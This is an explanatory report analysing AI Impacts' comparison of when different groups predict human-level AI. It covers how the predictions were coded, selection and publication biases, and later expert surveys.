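# AI Impacts' comparison of AI timeline predictions by AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others

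## How the predictions were sorted and what the comparison found

AI Impacts is a nonprofit research group that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Impacts*, and it has since run large surveys of AI researchers, including *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). One of its first projects was about AI timelines, which are predictions of when human-level AI will exist. Human-level AI can do roughly what people can do intellectually. People have made such predictions since the 1950s, and the predicted dates span centuries.

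In late May 2015, AI Impacts (2015) published a page that sorted a collection of these predictions by who had made them. The current version, *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, dates from 9 November 2020. It divides the predictors into four groups: AGI researchers, who work on artificial general intelligence (a single system able to handle the whole range of intellectual tasks); other AI researchers; futurists; and everyone else. AGI researchers and futurists typically named years in the early 2030s, other AI researchers named years roughly two decades later, and the remaining group named years around 2100. AI Impacts calls people who expect AI soon "optimistic" and people who expect it late "pessimistic", but these labels refer only to timing, so "earlier" and "later" are safer words.

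AI Impacts concluded that either some groups know more than others or some groups' dates are biased, for instance because people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field. Both explanations require the differences between groups to be real, but those differences come from only 41 predictions.

### Where the predictions came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI and then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned the collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI analysed and categorised the predictions, and in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) they counted 95 that gave a date for AI's arrival.

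AI Impacts (2015) described how it edited those 95 entries in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a companion page dated 20 May. It removed summary results of large surveys, which had been listed as if each were one person's prediction. It also removed duplicates of the same statement from different sources, and repeat predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. Repeats were common. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each appear at least twice in the original list. AI Impacts removed some other entries because they had been collected in a biased way that it could not correct, or because they did not seem to be about general AI. It also added a few predictions it knew of. The final dataset had 65 entries, so AI Impacts must have removed more than 30.

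Cutting a third of the dataset left the median prediction at 2030 on Armstrong and Sotala's own measure, but moved the mean from 2040 to 2046. The mean is a poor guide here. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, left one prediction off a chart because it named the year 3012, and a single date like that adds roughly 15 years to an average of about 60 entries. AI Impacts did not report how the cuts affected each group separately.

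### From a statement to a year

Few people who talk about the future of AI give both a year and a probability, so AI Impacts had to convert their statements into a common format to compare them. The main format is the "minimum probable year", or minPY, the earliest year from which a person's statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist.

A prediction that AI will arrive in about 2045 implies that AI will probably exist from 2045 onward, but not that it will probably exist in 2044. Its minPY is therefore 2045.

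AI Impacts records only what a prediction's words imply. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, AI Impacts records the date as 3000, because a person who expects AI in 2900 could have said the same thing as a person who expects it in 2050. It warns that such a speaker almost certainly thought AI was more likely than not to exist by a much earlier date.

The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY), the counterpart of minPY, is the latest year in which a statement implies that AI is still unlikely. Someone who says AI will not exist in 2050 gets a maxIY of 2050 and no minPY. Statements like this are probably why the group sizes that AI Impacts gives for minPY add up to 59 and not 65.

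A person's minPY is an upper limit on the date by which they thought AI would probably exist. If someone thinks AI will probably exist by 2020 but an interviewer asks them only about 2060, they will say yes, and their minPY will be 2060.

Armstrong had coded the statements differently. *AI timeline prediction data* sets out his rules, which give every statement one "median" date. If the speaker named a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year, and if the speaker gave a range, he used its midpoint. A prediction that AI will come "within about 100 years" can therefore become a date 50 years away, while "in about 100 years" stays at 100. AI Impacts doubted that people who choose one phrase over the other differ by half a century, and minPY puts both at 100 years. Both methods handle some statements badly, because Armstrong's midpoint gives too much weight to the word "within" and minPY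 gives too much to the year 3000.

In the edited collection, the choice moves the overall median from 2030 to 2037, a small shift compared with the gaps between groups. But the coding may not affect every group equally. The minPY is accurate for a professional who answers a direct question about a 50% chance, but far too late for a journalist or philosopher who remarks that AI will surely be here by some distant year. If the leftover group contains more remarks like that, the coding partly explains why its predictions are later.

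### What each group named

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, describes the sorting into groups as quick and imprecise, based mostly on Christiano's knowledge of the people and their fields, plus some web searches. Christiano did not think he had looked at the predicted dates before assigning people to groups, though he probably already knew some of the dates.

For predictions from 2000 onward, AI Impacts gives these figures:

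| Group | Number of predictions | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The median AGI researcher predicted human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher. AI Impacts also describes the gap between the two groups as ranging from about five years to at least sixty, because its size depends on which predictions are compared. When each group's predictions are ordered by date and compared at the same relative position, the AGI researchers' dates are about five years earlier among the earliest predictions and sixty or more years earlier among the latest. Most of the gap comes from AI researchers who think human-level AI is very far off, and the AGI group has almost no such members.

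For almost any year this century, the share of AGI researchers who predicted AI by then is at least 20 percentage points higher than the share of other AI researchers who did. Grace adds that about 85% of AGI researchers, which is 11 of the 13, named an earlier date than the median AI researcher did.

The five-year and sixty-year figures are less reliable than the 18-year figure. When 13 people are ordered by their predictions, each accounts for nearly eight percentiles, so the results near either end depend on one or two people in each group.

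### How much the data can bear

The comparison included only six futurists and six others, so the medians for these groups are also unreliable. AI Impacts gives the median for "others" as 2101 in its table of group medians, but uses 2062 for what should be the same group in a second table on the same page, which compares public statements with surveys. It does not explain the difference.

A single edit to the collection between the two tables could explain the 39-year change, because the median of six values is the midpoint between the third and the fourth, which can be far apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six dates are 2030, 2045, 2062, 2140, 2200 and 2300. The median is 2101, the midpoint of 2062 and 2140. If the person who said 2200 is removed or moved to another group, the median becomes 2062. Adding one person with an early date has the same effect. AI Impacts warned that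 it kept editing the collection and that its descriptions might lag behind.

If six people are a random sample from some population, the chance that all six fall on the same side of the population's median is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. A 95% confidence interval for the median therefore has to run from the earliest of the six answers to the latest. Despite the figure of 2101, the true median could be close to almost any of those answers.

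Grace gave little weight to the contrast between futurists and others. She suspected that Christiano may have classified people as futurists based on how confident they sounded about futuristic technology. If so, people who expected AI soon were more likely to be labeled futurists, and the seventy-year gap between the two medians is partly a result of how people were classified. The distinction between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is more reliable because it depends on what a person works on.

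Timing is a separate worry. The predictions since 2000 span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether AGI researchers had simply spoken earlier than the rest. Suppose that everybody always says AI is 30 years away. A person who speaks in 2000 names 2030 and a person who speaks in 2012 names 2042, and the two look as though they disagree. Something like this does seem to have happened among the predictions from before 2000. The seven AI researchers in that older set have a median of 1988, against 2031 for the eight futurists. AI Impacts put at least part of the difference down to the AI researchers having spoken mostly in the field's first years. (The older set contains no AGI researchers.)

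After 2000, differences in when people made their predictions could explain much less of the gap between the groups. Even if every AGI researcher had made a prediction at the start of a 12-year span and every other AI researcher at the end, and all had predicted AI the same number of years ahead, their predicted dates would differ by only 12 years. The actual gap was 18 years between the medians and 60 years at the late end of the predictions.

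A large part of both groups comes from one series of interviews, which allows a more direct comparison. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist writer, asked 37 experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) lists 27 of his interviewees as part of the MIRI dataset, and classes 10 of them as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. If none of them were removed in the editing, Kruel's interviews supply 10 of the 13 AGI researchers in the table above and 13 of the 16 other AI researchers. These people answered nearly the same question within about two years of one another. Their median date was 2031 for the AGI researchers and 2062 for the other AI researchers. Neither the timing of the statements nor loose wording can explain this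 31-year gap, and it is the best evidence in the collection that the two groups really disagreed.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had helped to commission the original collection, revisited it in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research and grant-making organisation. His *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* groups the 65 predictions by the social circles of the people who made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit set of futurists who had met in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or who kept in regular touch with people on those lists. Kruel's interviews accounted for 23. (AI Impacts counted 27; the difference may reflect later deletions, or interviewees whom Muehlhauser put among the futurists.) Together the three clusters make up 46 of the 65 predictions, or about 70%, which narrows what the comparison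 is about.

Muehlhauser also thought the search could have biased the sample. Contractors for MIRI did the searching. MIRI had created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. People with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different predictions, and Muehlhauser came across several in his own reading that the collection lacks. The problem is most serious for the group of "other AI researchers", because readers will naturally take its 16 members to represent the AI field. Most of them are people who replied when one interviewer with an interest in the subject wrote to them, so the collection can't be used to tell whether the typical AI researcher of 2012 would have said 2051. The futurists had been talking to one another for years, so six of them do not amount to six independent opinions.

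Armstrong re-examined the groups in 2016, and Grace published his figures in her post about an error in the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike. He used all the predictions, including those from before 2000, and counted the years from when each prediction was made to the date it named. This removes the timing problem, because a prediction of "20 years" counts the same whether it was made in 1965 or 2010. Among AGI researchers, 54% named a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of others. The order was reversed for dates more than 75 years away, which were named by 8% of AGI researchers, 23% of other AI researchers, 20% of futurists and 50% of others.

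AGI researchers were twice as likely as AI researchers to name a date in the 10-to-25-year window, but Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He gave only percentages, so the counts and the test that follow are this report's own calculation. The smallest counts that fit his figures are 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 AI researchers, or 13 of 35 people in total.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, asks how easily chance alone could produce such a split. Hand out the 13 "in the window" labels at random among the 35 people. On average 4.8 of them will land on AGI researchers. The probability that exactly seven do is

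C(13,7) × C(22,6) / C(35,13) ≈ 0.087,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Seven or more land on AGI researchers with a probability of about 0.114. In the other direction, the splits that are at least as improbable as the observed one are those with two or fewer, and they add about 0.043. The sum, the two-sided p-value, is about 0.16. If AGI researchers and other AI researchers had exactly the same habits, a split this uneven or more so would still turn up about one time in six.

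This does not show that the groups agree. The test ignores most of the information in the dates, and the medians from Kruel's interviews differ in the same direction as Armstrong's percentages. A sample of 35 was unlikely to give a clear answer. Detecting a true difference between 54% and 27% four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, would take roughly 50 people in each group. Those people would also have to be independent of one another, and Kruel's interviewees and the mailing-list futurists were not.

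## Whether the gap shows selection or knowledge

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found no difference between experts and non-experts in the same collection of predictions, three years before AI Impacts made its comparison. It split the 95 dated predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, and counted how many years ahead each one placed human-level AI. The figure was 16 to 25 years for 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%). Charts of the two groups looked almost identical to each other and to a chart of 15 predictions that had already failed. If this was right, there was no gap for AI Impacts to explain, and neither expert knowledge nor the optimism that draws people into AI had a visible effect on the dates.

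### The misread column

The finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace noticed that the public data had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts, but had eight columns for how a person had arrived at a prediction, such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" column seems to have covered experts who gave a gut judgement without reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. It would therefore exclude an AI researcher who argued from a model of hardware progress but include a journalist who repeated AI researchers' opinions.

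Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this column as a list of experts. It marks 62 predictions and leaves 33 unmarked, which exactly matches the group sizes in their paper, and no other column could plausibly have been the one they used. Five of the people with repeat predictions appear in both groups. These repeats make up only a little over 10% of the data, but other people were in the wrong group too. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were counted as non-experts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an expert. Mixing two groups like this makes any real difference between them look smaller.

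Both authors accepted the correction. Sotala explained on his website that a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant had led to a wrong conclusion in the paper. He still thought that experts were poor at predicting AI, because they disagree widely about dates, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise in this area is hard to acquire. These are reasons to doubt the accuracy of experts' predictions, but they don't show that experts and non-experts predict the same dates.

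### How selection would work

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* assumes that a person's predicted date for human-level AI depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on influences that have little to do with AI research, such as general optimism or a view of past technological progress. People whose general outlook makes them expect fast progress are more likely to choose AI as a career, so AI researchers tend to predict earlier dates than equally informed outsiders. The same selection happens within the field, because AI researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI.

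Sorting people into groups biases the average of collected predictions only when some groups supply more predictions than others. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000, and 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted one or the other. AI Impacts therefore concluded that collected predictions are probably too early, by something on the order of decades. It applied this argument only to predictions based on personal judgement, because an explicit procedure that others can check leaves less room for optimism. It thought most AI predictions were based on judgement.

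*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, argues that selection could skew expert opinion even if all experts were perfectly rational and started from the same beliefs. People would still come across different evidence before choosing a career, and those whose evidence made a field look worthwhile would join it. The essay cites a survey of philosophers in which 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. One reader objected that, by Aumann's theorem, rational people who know each other to be rational should end up agreeing. But that would require researchers to share all their beliefs faster than they form new ones. The predictions of the AGI researchers and other AI researchers Kruel interviewed were 31 years apart, so the two groups had not converged.

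Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Suppose that everyone knows the same things about AI and that their expected dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. The 10% who expect AI earliest join the field, and nobody else does. Animal breeders, who also select the extreme end of a population, have tables for this calculation, and Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix* gives the average of a selected tenth as 1.755 standard deviations from the overall average. The people who join therefore name dates that are on average

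1.755 × 20 ≈ 35 years

earlier than the population's. Everyone else is about 4 years late, because the nine-tenths who stay out have to balance the tenth who join. The gap is 39 years, and no one in the example knows anything that the others don't.

If the half with the earliest expectations join instead, their average is 16 years early and everyone else's is 16 years late. The gap barely changes, at 32 years, but the joiners' bias falls by more than half. In general, if a share *p* of the population joins, the joiners' bias is (1 − *p*) times the gap. AI Impacts used the same reasoning when it assigned most of the gap to the smaller, selected group. If selection caused the whole 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, the AGI researchers would be about 16 years early if they were a tenth of the field, and 9 years early if they were half of it.

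Career choices also depend on money, supervisors and luck, so suppose the correlation between how early a person expects AI and how inclined they are to join the field is only 0.5. The effect then halves. A field made up of the keenest 10% would expect AI about 19.5 years earlier than everyone else, and about 17.5 years earlier than the average of equally informed people, which could itself be wrong. Moderate sorting is therefore enough to produce a gap like the one in the data.

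### Why knowledge could produce the same gap

Now suppose that people join AGI research regardless of when they expect AI, and that they then learn from the work that human-level AI is 18 years closer than they had thought. The gap between the medians would again be 18 years, but without any selection, so we can't distinguish the two explanations by the size of the gap.

Grace considered whether the shapes of the curves could distinguish between three explanations for the gap. If AGI researchers underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy), their predicted waiting times might be some fraction of the AI researchers', perhaps half. Selection would leave mainly the early part of the AI researchers' curve. Expertise might rule out dates that insiders know to be wrong, or narrow the range of predictions. All three produce similar graphs and roughly fit the data, so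 she thought little could be inferred from the shapes. However, she found it hard to imagine that selection played no part.

The order of the groups doesn't help much more in telling selection from knowledge. Other AI researchers fall between AGI researchers and the public, as they should if information about AI spreads outwards from the people closest to the work. Futurists fit this account less well, because as a group they don't do the research, yet their dates were as early as the AGI researchers'. That is what one would expect if optimism were the cause, but the futurist group is too small and too loosely defined to show which explanation is right.

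Research on expertise gives some reason to doubt the knowledge explanation. Armstrong and Sotala summarise studies in which experts perform well when tasks repeat and feedback comes quickly. Human-level AI would arrive only once, and most people who predict it get no feedback for decades. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* was more cautious about this evidence, because experts can predict the outcomes of chemical reactions and they predicted the Higgs boson. How well experts can predict AI timelines therefore depends a great deal on what kind of problem it is, which AI Impacts had not investigated in depth.

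Wishful thinking could also explain the gap, and one version of it can be tested. The "Maes-Garreau law" holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, but in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (−0.017), although older people should predict shorter waits if they hope to live to see AI.

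Large gaps can also appear between people who do the same kind of work. In one of its later surveys, AI Impacts found that AI researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Neither a difference in knowledge of AI nor selection for optimism obviously explains this gap.

Asking people to predict when AI will arrive before they choose a field, and again some years later, would help separate selection from knowledge. Early dates from the start would suggest selection, while dates that moved after people joined would suggest learning, or enthusiasm picked up from colleagues. The MIRI dataset mostly has one date per person, so it can't be used for this test.

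### Whether the gap limits the bias

AI Impacts argued that selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups' predictions, because it could think of several reasons why AGI researchers would name earlier dates and few why they would name later ones. The gaps are roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several decades more between AI researchers and others.

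This holds only if nothing pushes the other way. The gap is a sum:

gap = effect of selection + effect of knowledge + effect of other biases,

where each term is the number of years by which it makes AGI researchers' dates earlier. If no term is negative, selection can't exceed 18 years. But suppose that people enter AGI research full of hope, find out how hard the problems are, and move their dates 10 years later. Knowledge then contributes −10. With no other biases, selection has to contribute 28 years to leave a gap of 18. AI Impacts says in the same passage that "expertise could go either way", which is enough to undo the limit.

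The "several decades more" gap between AI researchers and others has an even weaker basis. The gap is 50 years if the median for the others is 2101, but 11 years if it is 2062, the figure AI Impacts uses for the same group elsewhere.

Another problem is that a bias affecting every group equally creates no gap between them. If people who expect AI to arrive late seldom say so, whatever their profession, every median in the collection is too early.

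### Predictions that never enter the record

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* deals with this second kind of distortion, which depends on what people say and what others write down. People tend to state beliefs they think are unusual, which favours very early and very late dates. People who expect human-level AI in ten years also have more reason to write about its consequences than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers are probably more interested in printing their work.

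Other biases come from how predictions are collected. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in a text conversation that it is human. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins (Kurzweil 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*). Their claims were equally definite, but the original collection counted Kurzweil as predicting AI and left Kapor out, even though the formal prediction in the bet was Kapor's negative one, as *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records.

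AI Impacts calls claims like Kapor's "reverse predictions" and tried to reduce the problem in its edited version. But his statement has no minPY, so the medians still exclude him, and excluding people like him makes the medians earlier.

The collection had also included several predictions of "70 years" from people who apparently had to choose between AI within 70 years, much later, or never. It recorded the first answer as a date and left out the other two, so the recorded date depends mostly on the timeframe in the question.

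Some predictions are missing because they were never made. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. Placing each date in the middle of its decade gives a median of 2050 for all ten people, but 2025 for the five who mention AI.

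### Statements against surveys

These problems should affect surveys less. People usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, they answer anonymously, and answering takes far less effort than writing a book. AI Impacts therefore compared the medians of public statements with those of surveys of similar people and treated the difference as a rough measure of publication bias.

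Apart from Kruel's interviews, the comparison used five surveys, which AI Impacts describes in a list of timeline surveys. The AGI-09 survey covered 21 people at a conference on AGI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) questioned 35 people at a conference on AGI's impacts. Klein, a blogger, polled 888 of his readers. AI@50 was an informal poll of conference-goers, and Bainbridge's survey covered 26 technology experts.

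| Survey | Median of comparable statements | Survey median | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| AI@50 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within range |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts puts the difference "on the order of a decade". On a separate page, it gives a range of zero to two decades for the individual surveys and concludes that publication bias makes the median statement earlier by less than a decade.

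The evidence is weaker than the table's seven rows make it look. AI Impacts notes that both columns include Kruel's interviews. These probably supply most of the researchers' statements, so the first two rows largely compare people with themselves. The 11-year difference among AI researchers could come from as few as three people outside Kruel's series.

Three more rows compare a survey with a range spanning 11 to 32 years, which a survey can easily fall inside. Two of those survey medians are also imprecise. AI Impacts' list puts Klein's between 2030 and 2050, and AI@50's more than 50 years away, so in 2056 at the earliest. That leaves AGI-09, which had 21 respondents, and Bainbridge. The survey date in the Bainbridge row is later than the statements only because the row uses 2062 for the "others". With 2101, the figure in AI Impacts' own table of group medians, the survey would be 16 years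 earlier than the statements.

The comparison may, however, hide some publication bias, because surveys often ask for a person's date directly, while the minPY of a public statement is only an upper limit on that date. A difference of about a decade is plausible, but these surveys can't establish it.

Even a reliable figure would measure only the bias in who speaks and who gets recorded. Surveys of AI researchers still sample people who chose to enter AI, and AI Impacts warned that several of its survey groups probably over-represent people who expect human-level AI soon. If selection makes researchers' dates too early, it affects both columns of the table.

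## Whether later surveys found the same gaps

People who survey AI researchers can't remove selection effects, but they can ask several groups the same question at about the same time, as Kruel did in his interviews.

### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and received 170 responses. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that does most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. These are the answers for a 50% chance:

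| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2073 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2092 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2097 |
| The 100 most-cited AI scientists | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 2072 |

The median date at the AGI conferences was ten years earlier than among the most-cited scientists. That is the same direction as in AI Impacts' comparison, but about half the size of its 18-year gap. (AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives 2040 for the most-cited scientists too, which would leave no gap, but 2040 is the median for all 170 responses.)

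The means show no gap. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers can change a mean substantially. A single answer of 3000 among 72 raises it by 13 years. Still, the answers are spread so widely that at least one person at the AGI conferences must have thought HLMI was two centuries away. Almost none of the AGI researchers in the MIRI dataset expected a very late date.

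Different response rates complicate the comparison. The AGI conference-goers knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted them, and were more than twice as likely to reply as the most-cited scientists. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, refused to fill in what he called a biased questionnaire. If other sceptics also stayed away, the most-cited group probably lost more of them, and the true gap is wider than ten years. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply and got three answers. The two from the most-cited group named earlier dates than their colleagues, not the later dates expected if sceptics had stayed away, but two answers are too few to settle the question.

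The closest replication of the 2015 comparison was a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They approached random attendees at ICML and IJCAI, two large mainstream AI conferences, and at HLAI, a joint conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI meeting. They received complete answers from 119 people at ICML and IJCAI and 45 at HLAI. It is unclear which group was more likely to complete the survey, because the paper gives completion rates of 37.5% for ICML and IJCAI and 50.6% for HLAI, but its counts imply 42% and 37.5%, respectively.

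The questionnaire asked how many years it would be until AI could do a given share of the tasks people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. It avoided the term AGI. Some questions allowed many specialised systems to share the work, and others required one broadly capable system.

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors then fitted a regression to the logarithm of each person's answer for a 50% chance:

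log(years) = baseline + role + region + gender + *b* × (1 if the person attended HLAI, otherwise 0).

Because the equation is in logarithms, raising *e* to the coefficient *b* gives an HLAI attendee's predicted wait as a fraction of the wait predicted by a similar person at ICML or IJCAI. For the hardest scenario, *b* is −0.774 and *e*^−0.774 ≈ 0.46, so the wait is 54% shorter. If a researcher at ICML predicts 50 years, a similar researcher at HLAI would predict about 23.

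| Scenario | Median wait, all respondents | *b* | p-value | Shorter wait at HLAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 10 years | −0.378 | 0.061 | 31% |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 25 years | −0.676 | 0.002 | 49% |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 32.5 years | −0.687 | under 0.001 | 50% |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 50 years | −0.624 | 0.002 | 46% |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 50 years | −0.774 | under 0.001 | 54% |

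The percentages assume natural logarithms. The paper doesn't state the base, but the calculation used the programming language R, where natural logarithms are the default. With base 10 the reductions would be 58% to 83%.

The regression controls for a person's role (student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive or founder), the continent they live on and their gender, so the gap doesn't come from HLAI having attracted more company founders, for example. Overconfidence doesn't explain it either. On the survey's near-term questions, 41 of the 157 experts gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%. Adding a variable for those people left the HLAI coefficients only slightly smaller, between −0.317 and −0.737.

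These results don't separate selection from knowledge, because people choose whether to attend a conference on human-level AI. Some may have gone to HLAI because they already expected AI soon, while others may have come to expect it soon through years of AGI work. Both groups appear in the data as HLAI attendees who predicted a short wait.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, because the span between their 10% and 90% dates was shorter. But halving all of someone's waiting times also halves that span. The coefficients for the span (−0.527 to −0.855) are close to those for the median wait, so the two groups were about equally uncertain relative to how far away they placed AI. Attendees also disagreed far more within each group than between the groups. Conference, role, region and gender together explain only 6% to 16% of the variation in the logarithm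 of the wait.

Whenever both groups answered the same question, the AGI researchers' median wait was shorter, by roughly 25% to 60%. Müller and Bostrom's AGI group expected to wait 28 years, 24% less than the 37 years expected by the most-cited scientists. In Kruel's interviews, the difference was about 60%. The AGI community was small, though, so some people may have answered more than one of these surveys.

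### Do outsiders expect AI later?

The latest dates in the 2015 comparison came from six people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. In a much larger survey, reported in Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), non-experts gave the earliest dates. Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom's results were too early because AGI researchers, who are predisposed to early dates, were their largest group. He put their HLMI question to 200 authors from mainstream AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts. The median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the robotics experts and 2039 for the non-experts.

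The answers from Walsh's experts at least partly support his suspicion about AGI researchers. Using the same definition of HLMI, they gave dates more than 20 years later than the overall median of 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. But the most-cited scientists in that survey had said 2050, so the AGI researchers can't account for the whole difference. AI Impacts' list of surveys shows a similar pattern. Up to 2013, when many respondents came from AGI conferences, the medians ranged from 2035 to 2050. Surveys of mainstream AI authors in 2016, 2019 and 2022 gave 2061, 2059 and 2060, even though AI had improved a great deal in the meantime.

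The non-experts represent the public poorly. They were readers of *The Conversation*, a news site for academic writing, who followed a link in an article about an AI program that had beaten top poker players and which jobs machines might take over. Of these readers, 85% had a degree, and all were interested enough in AI to finish a questionnaire that first asked about 70 occupations. Much like AGI researchers, they had selected themselves by interest, but they lacked the researchers' technical knowledge.

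The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, found that the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (generalists with an accurate forecasting record) and 1,400 members of the public, weighted to match the US population. According to the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. For example, 23% of experts but only 6% of the public thought AI would master FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2030.

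The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Walsh asked for the date of one distant event, while most of LEAP's questions concern measurable changes by 2030 or 2040, such as the share of working hours that involve AI. The studies are also more than eight years apart. Experts' dates moved much earlier in that time, so experts may now expect AI sooner than the public does, even if the public's views hardly changed. LEAP's sample is much closer to the general population, so I would trust it over Walsh's for what the public now thinks. We can't learn much from either study about the six "others" of 2015, because each of them had made a public prediction.

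Superforecasters are a more useful set of outsiders, because organisers choose them for their accuracy rather than their interest in AI. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts, nine of them specialists in the subject, answered, and forecasting closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 14-year gap fits the 2015 pattern, in which people outside the field gave later dates.

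### How far the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts' own surveys of AI authors show that changing the question can easily produce gaps this large. In 2016 it asked 352 authors about a stricter version of HLMI, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was 45 years. It also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same event, and the median estimate was about 120 years.

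The difference persisted in the 2023 survey, where respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the automation of all occupations a 50% chance by 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers no firm explanation, though the two questions were presented differently. The question about occupations came after questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

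Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Half of the 2023 respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which put a 50% chance 34 years away. This 17-year difference is almost as large as the 18-year gap in the 2015 data, where the predictors had no common question or definition. Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2018 conference survey largely avoid this problem because the groups being compared saw the same wording.

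Events can move predicted dates just as far. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but authors from the new venues held similar views, so the change of sample doesn't explain the shift.

The journal paper also tested for participation bias, the risk that people with unusual views were more likely to answer, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This suggests that the mix of respondents was close to the mix of people invited. But those who answered may still expect different dates from the roughly 85% of people invited in 2023 who didn't. If people who expect AI soon were keener to reply in every group, the groups' response rates could still be similar.

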